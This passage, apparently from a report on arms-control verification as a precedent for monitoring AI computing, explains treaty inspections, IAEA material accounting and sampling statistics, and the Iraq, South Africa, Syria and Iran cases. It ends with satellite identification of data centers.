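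The escorts told the team leader how many items were at the site and marked them on a diagram. The team of up to ten inspectors had 24 hours and could split into groups of two or more. They could look inside only those buildings, containers and vehicles that were large enough to hold a treaty item. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, a US-Soviet text of December 1989, set the tolerances. A measurement within 3 percent of the declared figure was acceptable, and a container was large enough if each of its dimensions was at least 99 percent of the item's. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves, but the escorts took them on request with the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print.

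Even if the count at each base is right, the total will be wrong if the host shows the same missile at two bases. The INF teams partly guarded against this by inspecting up to ten sites at once during the first count. They could determine a missile's type by measuring it, but couldn't identify the individual missile. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, solved this by giving every long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, which inspectors compared with the list. The treaty's inspection annex, published by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit), let the escorts choose where inspectors stood to read the number, as long as the inspectors could see it.

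Finally, the team wrote a report at the site within four hours of finishing. If a question remained unresolved, the report included the host's explanation and the photographs, and the host could add comments. Both team leaders signed it. They recorded facts and left their governments to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation.

The INF Treaty was easier to verify than a treaty with a limit above zero because it would eventually permit no missiles of the banned types. After the last eliminations in May 1991, finding a single banned missile at any site would have proved a violation, so inspectors would not have needed to count the rest.

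### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Visits to bases could not show that a factory had stopped making banned missiles. The hardest case was a Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

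The United States therefore won the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter and watched the only exits, one railway line and one road. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

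A size rule determined which vehicles the inspectors could look inside. Under the 1989 memorandum, the Soviet side had to open every railcar at Votkinsk that was at least 14 m long, and every truck with a cargo section of that length. At Magna, where the products were single rocket motors, the limits were much smaller, and the rule covered any vehicle that could hold a load 3.25 m long and 1.02 m in diameter. All other vehicles passed unopened, which spared the host most of the disruption and kept the inspectors away from most of the plant's business. The rule worked because a rocket stage is one long casing packed with solid fuel and can't be taken out piece by piece in a van. It would not work at a chip factory, because several of the products can fit in a briefcase.

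Opening a railcar revealed only a sealed canister, which could hold either an SS-20 or an SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a canister and have the Soviet side open it. They could also pass each missile railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The length distinguished the two missiles, since the stage was 2.87 m long on the SS-20 and 3.07 m on the SS-25. The machine had to be designed so that it could not image the parts of the missile that the two governments had agreed were off limits.

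CargoScan was not ready until January 1990, and the Soviet side then objected to its safety procedures and to the way it stored data on magnetic tape. On March 1 a railcar came out with a missile, and Soviet officials refused to have it scanned. The Americans kept it under watch in a building by the gate for eight days. On March 9 the Soviet side opened the canister for the inspectors, took the missile away, and sent out two more unscanned. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and that officials feared opponents of the next arms treaties would exploit it. Experts from both sides settled the technical points in five days at Votkinsk, and the machine was working by the end of the month. By then the treaty had been in force for almost two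 years, and the best check on what was in the canisters had been the eight openings a year.

### Telling two missiles apart by their neutrons

The same confusion arose at former SS-20 bases, where the Soviet Union planned to move SS-25s. American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20. The treaty did not let inspectors open such canisters freely, because the SS-25 was a legal weapon whose design was secret. But the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, a difference inspectors could measure from outside the canister.

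Plutonium gives off neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile canister. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark neutron readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and Soviet escorts confirmed the data. On later inspections, teams measured each canister from outside and compared the result with the benchmark. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the missile passed if the two differed by no more than 50 percent. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The margin could be this wide because an SS-20, with three warheads, should give off roughly three times as many neutrons as an SS-25, with one.

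Whatever the readings showed, the team could then pick one canister at random and have it opened. This made up for a weakness in the neutron test, which indicates how many warheads are present but not which type of missile is carrying them. An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed.

The host also needed to trust the detector, since a device that records neutrons might record other things. Under the 1989 memorandum, the inspecting side had to deliver three detectors. The host chose one to buy and had 30 days to examine it. The others stayed in sealed containers at the airport, in a store that neither side could enter alone. If the inspecting government wanted to hide spying equipment in a detector, it could not have known which of the three the host would keep.

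Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and each used all 60. According to Sandia Lab News, American engineers had designed the detectors for this one comparison, but inspectors under the later treaties used them for another purpose.

### Counting warheads under covers

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. To check the warhead limit, inspectors had to look inside the nose of a missile.

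Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places that held only non-deployed ones. The first START treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a visit to a base now combined checking the data and counting the warheads on a missile, which used to take separate inspections. The permanent watch at the Votkinsk missile plant, which had continued under START, ended in 2009. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant.

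At a missile base, the escorts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile. Its crew put a separate cover over each warhead and exposed the front section, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. They learned the number of warheads but little about their design, which nuclear states guard closely.

Some of the covered shapes might not be warheads, since missiles can also carry decoys. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could test the claim with a neutron detector. They first counted the neutrons that reach the detector from the surroundings, and called this background *B*. Then they measured the object for the same length of time. The host's claim stood if the new count *M* satisfied

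*M* ≤ *B* + 4√*B*

Suppose the background is 100 counts. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, here 10, so inspectors set the limit at 140, which a harmless object would rarely exceed by chance. A real warhead should exceed it easily. Glaser (2022) estimates in *Passive Radiation Detection Techniques for Absence Measurements* that about 100,000 neutrons escape from a typical plutonium warhead every second, enough to show up almost immediately.

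The test assumes that nobody has shielded the object. Glaser shows that 15 to 20 cm of plastic mixed with boron stops about 90 percent of the neutrons. The nose of a missile has little room for such shielding, but a storage container has plenty. Highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, gives off few neutrons even without shielding. Glaser and colleagues have therefore built a prototype that detects gamma rays and estimates how much shielding is in the way. In five minutes, it can confirm that there is less than 2 kg of highly enriched uranium behind the equivalent of 1 cm of lead. It outputs "absence confirmed", "inconclusive result" or "anomaly detected".

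The covers and the three fixed outputs both give the inspector an answer while withholding the data behind it. War on the Rocks calls this "filterability" and argues that any monitoring of AI computing would need it, though no one has proven that such monitoring could achieve it against a determined state.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 visits. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, which also ended the exchange of data. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but the US State Department reported that it could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes, almost six years after inspectors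 last counted warheads under it.

### Nuclear material and the limits of measurement

Counting is harder for the IAEA, since much of what it monitors does not come in units. Reactor fuel arrives in long metal assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count much as they would count missiles. But plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel handle gases, liquids and powders, which inspectors have to weigh and sample.

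The agency's basic method is material accounting. The operator of a plant keeps books, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. At the end of a period, usually a year, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The result should be zero if nothing is missing, but it almost never is, because each term is a measurement with its own error.

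The agency judges a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics of the agency have long argued that a modern design needs considerably less. The agency also aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, since converting it into a weapon might take no longer.

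Whether accounting alone can detect the loss of 8 kg depends on the size of the plant. Let *σ* be the typical error (the standard deviation) in the figure for unaccounted material. If the agency accepts a 5 percent risk of false alarm, it should raise the alarm when that figure exceeds 1.65*σ*. A theft has to be another 1.65*σ* above this threshold to trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. The smallest theft the agency can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3*σ*.

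Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 percent, a realistic target for such a plant, makes *σ* 80 kg. The smallest theft that accounting would reliably catch is then about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts every month would lower this to about 22 kg for a theft within a single month, because less material passes through in each period, but that is still more than enough for two bombs. A thief who took a little every month could take more than that over a year without being detected, especially if the error came from a badly calibrated instrument, which would be wrong in the same direction each time.

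In January 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that its older plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than expected over 25 years, about 3 percent of the total, though there was no sign of theft. Further study attributed most of the gap to plutonium in the waste and to radioactive decay, but 59 kg remained unexplained.

The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras. Each seal carries a pattern that is hard to copy. Inspectors record the pattern when they attach the seal, so they can tell later whether someone has opened or replaced it, though the seal does not keep anyone out of the container. Cameras take pictures of storage halls and fuel ponds for inspectors to review. As long as the seals are intact and the pictures have no gaps, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. Scher and Thiergart hope to establish this continuity of knowledge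 for AI chips. If a camera fails or a seal breaks by accident, the record is lost and inspectors have to measure again, which can be very difficult for spent fuel in a welded steel cask.

AI chips are separate items, so counting them would not involve this kind of measurement error. The count would still be difficult because there are so many chips.

### How many items to check

Inspectors who cannot check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a site declares *N* items, *d* of them are missing or false, and the inspectors pick *n* at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) ways to choose *n* items out of *N*. The number of choices that avoid every false item is C(*N* − *d*, *n*), because all the items must then come from the *N* − *d* good ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors find nothing wrong, so their chance of catching at least one false item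 is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

If the sample is a small part of the total, each pick has nearly the same chance, 1 − *d*/*N*, of landing on a good item. The formula is then close to

1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the items are false, 299 checks have a 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or just over 95 percent, of finding at least one of them. The table gives the number of checks needed for the same chance at other percentages of false items.

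| Share of items that are false | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the stock. If 10 of 1,000 items are false, the exact formula gives a sample of 258, and for any much larger stock with the same share of false items, the sample is close to 299. Sampling therefore suits large inventories, such as the chips in a data center. But 1 percent of a million chips is 10,000 chips, so the parties first have to decide how many missing items would matter. The IAEA derives this number from the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief needs the contents of four cans to reach that amount, and inspectors have to check 87 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding at least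 one of the four.

The thief could instead take 40 g from each of the 200 cans. Every can would then be false, but only by 2 percent, which is too little for a quick check to detect. The agency therefore checks many items roughly, to catch empty cans, and a few very precisely, to catch small losses. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a false item when they check it. If they recognize it only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299.

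Inspectors can detect widespread cheating by checking a few items at random on repeated visits. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each of the ten yearly visits to its bases under New START had examined one missile at random. The chance of catching an overloaded missile would have been 65 percent in the first year and 96 percent after three. At Votkinsk, suppose for illustration that 80 canisters left the plant in a year and one held an SS-20. Eight random openings would have had a 10 percent chance of finding it. If 20 canisters had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been 91 percent. The openings were unlikely to catch the Soviet Union smuggling out one missile, but they made it very risky to smuggle out a useful number.

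The calculation also depends on the procedures described earlier. Inspectors name the site late and pick the missile on the spot so that the host cannot predict which items they will choose. The freeze on movement and the serial numbers are meant to stop the host from replacing a false item with a good one after the inspectors have chosen.

Inspectors draw their sample from the host's list, so they cannot detect unlisted items outside the declared site by sampling, however large the sample. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material.

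The INF Treaty also limited where inspectors could go. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the US inspection agency, said after the first count in 1988 that his teams could go to specific sites in search of specific information, but that it was not an "anytime/anywhere" system. In early 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had transferred them before the treaty took effect and left them out of its data. American inspectors had been in East Germany during the 1988 count, but they had visited only the sites on the Soviet list.

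## How inspections have fared with undeclared and easily moved items

Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear program at the Tuwaitha research centre, south-east of Baghdad, which IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors came to check the declared fuel for the centre's two research reactors. They had no right to enter the nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent for a bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the inspectors found all the declared fuel in place. By then, Iraq was planning to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and make a bomb with it before inspectors could discover on a later visit that the fuel was missing.

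### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines that use a magnet several metres across to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium and separate out the lighter uranium-235. The United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, and few Western analysts expected anyone to use them again. The largest plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, needed over 100 megawatts, as much as a large data center. David Kay, who led some of the later inspections, wrote that the plant had no security fence and drew its power through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*.

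The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to admit inspectors to any site, and American intelligence agencies gave the inspectors leads. Iraq at first denied having a uranium enrichment program. Then an Iraqi engineer who had fled described the program's calutrons, which use large magnets to enrich uranium, to American officials, and satellites photographed trucks moving large discs between military bases. In June, guards kept inspectors out of one base until the equipment had gone. Guards at the next base, near Fallujah, also refused them entry, but an inspector climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by another exit. His colleagues chased the convoy and photographed the discs, which were calutron magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Within two weeks Iraq admitted to the program.

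The biological program stayed hidden for four more years. Its main factory, Al Hakam, stood in open desert, but Iraq told inspectors that the plant made animal feed. The inspectors collected sales records from foreign suppliers and found that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on his chicken farm, and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

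The IAEA's members responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that widens inspectors' rights. It lets inspectors visit any building at a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice or less, and take samples elsewhere in the country.

### Iraq in 2002–03

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In less than four months, a UN commission under Hans Blix made 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA made more than 200. They found some empty chemical warheads and about 70 missiles that could fly up to 33 km beyond the permitted 150 km, but no active nuclear, chemical or biological program.

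In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed much of its chemical and biological weapons stock without inspectors and with few records, partly to conceal how much it had held. As a result, it could not prove that it had none left. Twelve years later, nobody could tell from the remains in the soil how much anthrax it had poured away.

Satellite images did not settle whether Iraq had chemical weapons. On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the Security Council pictures of trucks beside bunkers and said the trucks were signs of chemical weapons. Blix replied nine days later that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

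Governments also started from very different suspicions. Suppose the inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding a weapons program if there was one. A government that was 90 percent sure beforehand would still be 73 percent sure after a search that found nothing, while a government that started at 30 percent would drop to 11. (The numbers are illustrative.)

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. But the *New York Times* revealed in 2014 that American troops had come across roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs from the 1980s between 2004 and 2011. These were leftovers, not the arsenal Powell had described, but it took an occupying army years to find them.

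### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections, and then greatly expanded its program. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees and dozens of sites, did much of the work. A vial can hold enough seed culture to start large-scale anthrax production, and according to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes in about ten months of wartime production.

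Satellites photographed the buildings, but their purpose was unclear. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to War on the Rocks. The strongest early evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and American suspicions remained unproven until scientists got into the city after the Soviet collapse. They mapped where the victims had been on 2 April, and most of the locations lay in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

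In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who let their experts visit four institutes in January 1991. The visitors saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions. They did not believe their hosts' innocent explanations, but they could not prove a violation. Alibek, who had helped to prepare the institutes for the visit, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

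Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and agreed to further visits, but these broke down within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The convention still has no inspectorate. War on the Rocks attributes this partly to the technology and partly to ordinary politics, since negotiators also disagreed about trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

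### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, each about 1.8 m long and containing roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa was preparing to test a bomb underground, and foreign governments pressed it to stop. South Africa later assembled the bombs and stored them indoors, near Pretoria.

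President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled in 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, declared its uranium to the IAEA, and revealed in March 1993 that it had once had the bombs. Inspectors therefore had to determine whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had ever made.

They did this from the daily logs of the enrichment plant. Such a plant splits its feed, *F*, into a product, *P*, and waste. The uranium-235 that goes in has to equal the uranium-235 that comes out, so

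*P* = *F* × (*x*f − *x*w) / (*x*p − *x*w)

where *x*f, *x*w and *x*p are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the waste and the product. Suppose a plant processed 300 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711 percent) into a 90 percent product, and its waste contained 0.32 percent. It would have made about 1,308 kg. If the waste really contained 0.30 percent, it would have made about 1,375 kg, and the extra 67 kg would be more than enough for another South African bomb. (These figures are also illustrative.) A tiny error in the waste records could therefore hide a weapon.

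South Africa's records showed a discrepancy at first. Inspectors spent about two years reviewing the logs, interviewing staff, and visiting the bomb factory and the test shafts. They concluded that the plant could have made about as much as South Africa had declared, and they found no sign that it had hidden any more. The government had shredded the bomb designs before its announcement, but inspectors could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy. This is even harder to confirm when designs are digital.

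### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the Associated Press (2026). An international operation removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents. But later investigations found that Bashar al-Assad's government had kept and used sarin, sulfur mustard and chlorine, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

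Chemical traces exposed part of the deception. Inspectors found nerve agent residues at a research centre where Syria had declared none. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, chemists found impurities that matched those in Syria's declared stock. Such samples could show that the declaration was false, but not where the rest of the weapons were.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to look further. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 other sites were involved in the old program. The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn* traces that figure to intelligence services and non-profit researchers, and reports that some of the sites may be in caves. In May 2026 a team visited several of the highest-priority sites in northern and central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, as well as separate chemicals, according to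 AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

A cooperative government does not guarantee a complete list either. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect to reach a fully accurate declaration. War in the region had forced the OPCW team to leave Syria in March.

### Particles at Iran's undeclared sites

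In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Commercial satellite images soon showed large underground halls under construction at Natanz. The rules Iran then followed did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the halls alone did not prove a violation. But inspectors who visited in February 2003 saw centrifuges (spinning machines that enrich uranium gas) so far advanced that Iran had probably tested them with uranium somewhere, though Iran said it had relied on simulations.

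The inspectors suspected Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran kept them from taking samples there until August, and by then it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium.

Environmental sampling works because nuclear activities release dust that is very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and machines with cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags. A laboratory then picks out single uranium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures their uranium-235 content. A particle that size contains around ten billion uranium atoms. If 20 percent of them are uranium-235, somebody has enriched the material, because no uranium ore contains nearly that much.

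Inspectors cannot tell from a uranium particle who enriched it. Some of the dust found in Iran was more highly enriched than any uranium Iran admitted to making. Iran said the dust came from imported second-hand parts, and the IAEA largely accepted this in 2005, after Pakistan had lent the agency centrifuge parts for comparison.

In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel pointed IAEA inspectors to another warehouse, at Turquzabad. Satellite images showed that containers had been removed from the site. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles, even though somebody had cleared the site and scraped the ground. They never learned where the contents of the containers had gone. In 2020 further samples revealed two more undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran, the IAEA's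 governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations over such sites, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### The uranium that inspectors lost

Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and they knew Iran's declared stock very well. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest, mostly from operating records. With some further enrichment, the total would be enough for about ten bombs.

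Iran stored the 440.9 kg of uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature. In that form, all of it would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Scientific American estimates that it is spread over dozens of containers, each weighing 25 to 50 pounds (11 to 23 kg) and shaped like a large scuba tank. One person could carry such a container, and it would be at most about one pixel wide in the sharpest commercial satellite images.

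Satellite images showed much of the activity around the material. On 9 June 2025, an Airbus satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at the Isfahan nuclear complex. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) reports that experts consulted by *Le Monde* considered the load consistent with dangerous or sensitive material, but some thought it might be a deception or a signal. The image could not show whether the containers held cylinders of uranium.

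Ten days later, 16 cargo trucks lined the access road to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, according to TWZ's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes*. By the next day, most had moved about a kilometre along the road, and bulldozers were working near the entrance. OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program* (2025) reports that the trucks seemed to be sealing the tunnels against an attack, but that Iran could also have used the chance to remove uranium. The images fit both explanations. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

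The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. It later regained access to most of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and it asked to check the stock there. Iran refused. The agency reported that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of such activity at the bombed sites without entering them. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more.

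Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March that a little over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had been at Isfahan at the last inspection. According to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), he believed it was still there because nobody watching by satellite or other means had seen signs of a transfer. In April he told the Associated Press that this was the agency's "best estimate", since inspectors could not check whether their seals were still in place.

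Satellite imagery is a weak basis for such an estimate. A convoy with heavy equipment would probably attract attention, but a van carrying twenty cylinders might not, and there was regular traffic at the tunnels. The estimate may well be right, since digging out a blocked tunnel is easy to notice, but only inspectors could replace it with a measurement.

By November 2026, inspectors had no access to Iran's declared facilities except the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out diversion. It also did not know the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had been unable to check the bombed sites for 17 months.

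The agency has not even located one of the plants that Iran declared. Iran reported a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. As of its November report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency might have learned of the plant much earlier, but in 2021 Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Also in 2021, Iran ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops, and the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

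Large construction remains easy to see. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, described a new fortified tunnel complex at Behjatabad, in central Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, reported that satellite images showed ground clearing began between 7 and 12 December 2025, work on an access road began on 11 January and the first heaps of tunnel rubble appeared on 28 April. The institute could not tell what the complex was for. It suggested missiles or other major weapons but did not rule out a nuclear purpose.

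### What exposed the hidden programs

Satellites helped in most of these cases by showing inspectors where to go, but they rarely showed what an object or building was for. The calutron magnets were an exception because they were large and someone had already described them. Physical traces were better evidence of past activity. They survived renovation at Kalaye and scraping at Turquzabad, and they did not depend on anyone's honesty, but they could not show how much material there had been or where it had gone. AI chips leave no comparable residue once they are removed from a room.

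Inspectors got quantities from records. The clearest case is the growth medium Iraq bought, because the figures came from foreign sellers and Iraq could not alter them. South Africa kept its own logs, but a forger would have had to make years of daily entries agree with each other, with the remaining uranium and with what the staff remembered. Likewise, a verifier counting a country's chips would do better with the manufacturers' sales records than with the owner's list alone.

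Insiders often provided the first lead, and the United States evidently still values them. In November 2026 it was offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. But insiders can lie. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a fleet of mobile germ laboratories, which Powell presented to the Security Council as fact. In February 2003, inspectors visited the site Curveball had named and found nothing to support his story. The right to enter undeclared places therefore protects states from false accusations as well as helping to catch violators.

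### Access after defeat

A sceptic can object that inspectors succeeded mostly in countries that could not refuse them or no longer wanted to. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted to be believed. The 2026 finds in Syria came after the fall of the government that had hidden the weapons. The United States and China would sign any agreement on AI as undefeated powers, so the failed visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories are the closer precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

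Iran's experience gives states a further reason to refuse inspections, since a government that fears an attack will hesitate to tell foreigners exactly where its most valuable equipment is. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings in the past 18 months. Tehran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

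The objection is strong, but it does not cover every case. Iran had not lost a war when the samples from Kalaye exposed its centrifuge tests in 2003, though American troops had just occupied neighboring Iraq. North Korea was under even less compulsion in 1992, when it let the IAEA begin routine inspections and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Samples from the plant where it did this showed that it had separated plutonium several times, over a longer period. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites that could have helped establish the true amount. The IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ordinary inspections had shown that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium it left out.

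## What satellite images show about a known data center

A large AI data center is easier to recognize than Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya was, because some of its equipment has to be outdoors. Almost all the electricity that goes into chips turns into heat, so a site drawing 300 MW has to get rid of about 300 MW of heat, day and night. That usually takes long rows of outdoor fans.

### What stands outside the halls

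In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a guide to these outdoor features, based mainly on American sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Analysts can identify most of the features in images with 50 cm pixels, which several companies sell.

| Feature | What it does | How it looks from above | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Houses the racks of chips | The largest building on the site, usually with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
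| Substation | Converts grid power to a lower voltage | A grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on the site | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Take over if the main supply fails | Narrow boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Release heat, mostly by evaporating water | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm |
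| Air-cooled chillers | Cool the water or air for the hall and blow the heat outside | Container-like boxes with many small fans | 50 cm for the boxes, under 30 cm for the fans |
| Cleared ground | First stage of construction | A patch of bare or disturbed earth | 10 m |

A warehouse can be as large as a data center and have the same pale roof, but trucks and loading bays line its edges. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, explains in its *Methodology* for studying data centers that cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

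Not every site shows all three. In China and in hot countries, the substation is often inside its own building. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Some data centers have no power plant on site because they buy electricity from one many kilometres away. A substation next to a data hall may also serve a neighbour. The Federation of American Scientists therefore treats these patterns as guidelines, and it doubts that analysts could reliably identify even a very large data center without already knowing where to look.

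### Building stages and the steel at Ajman

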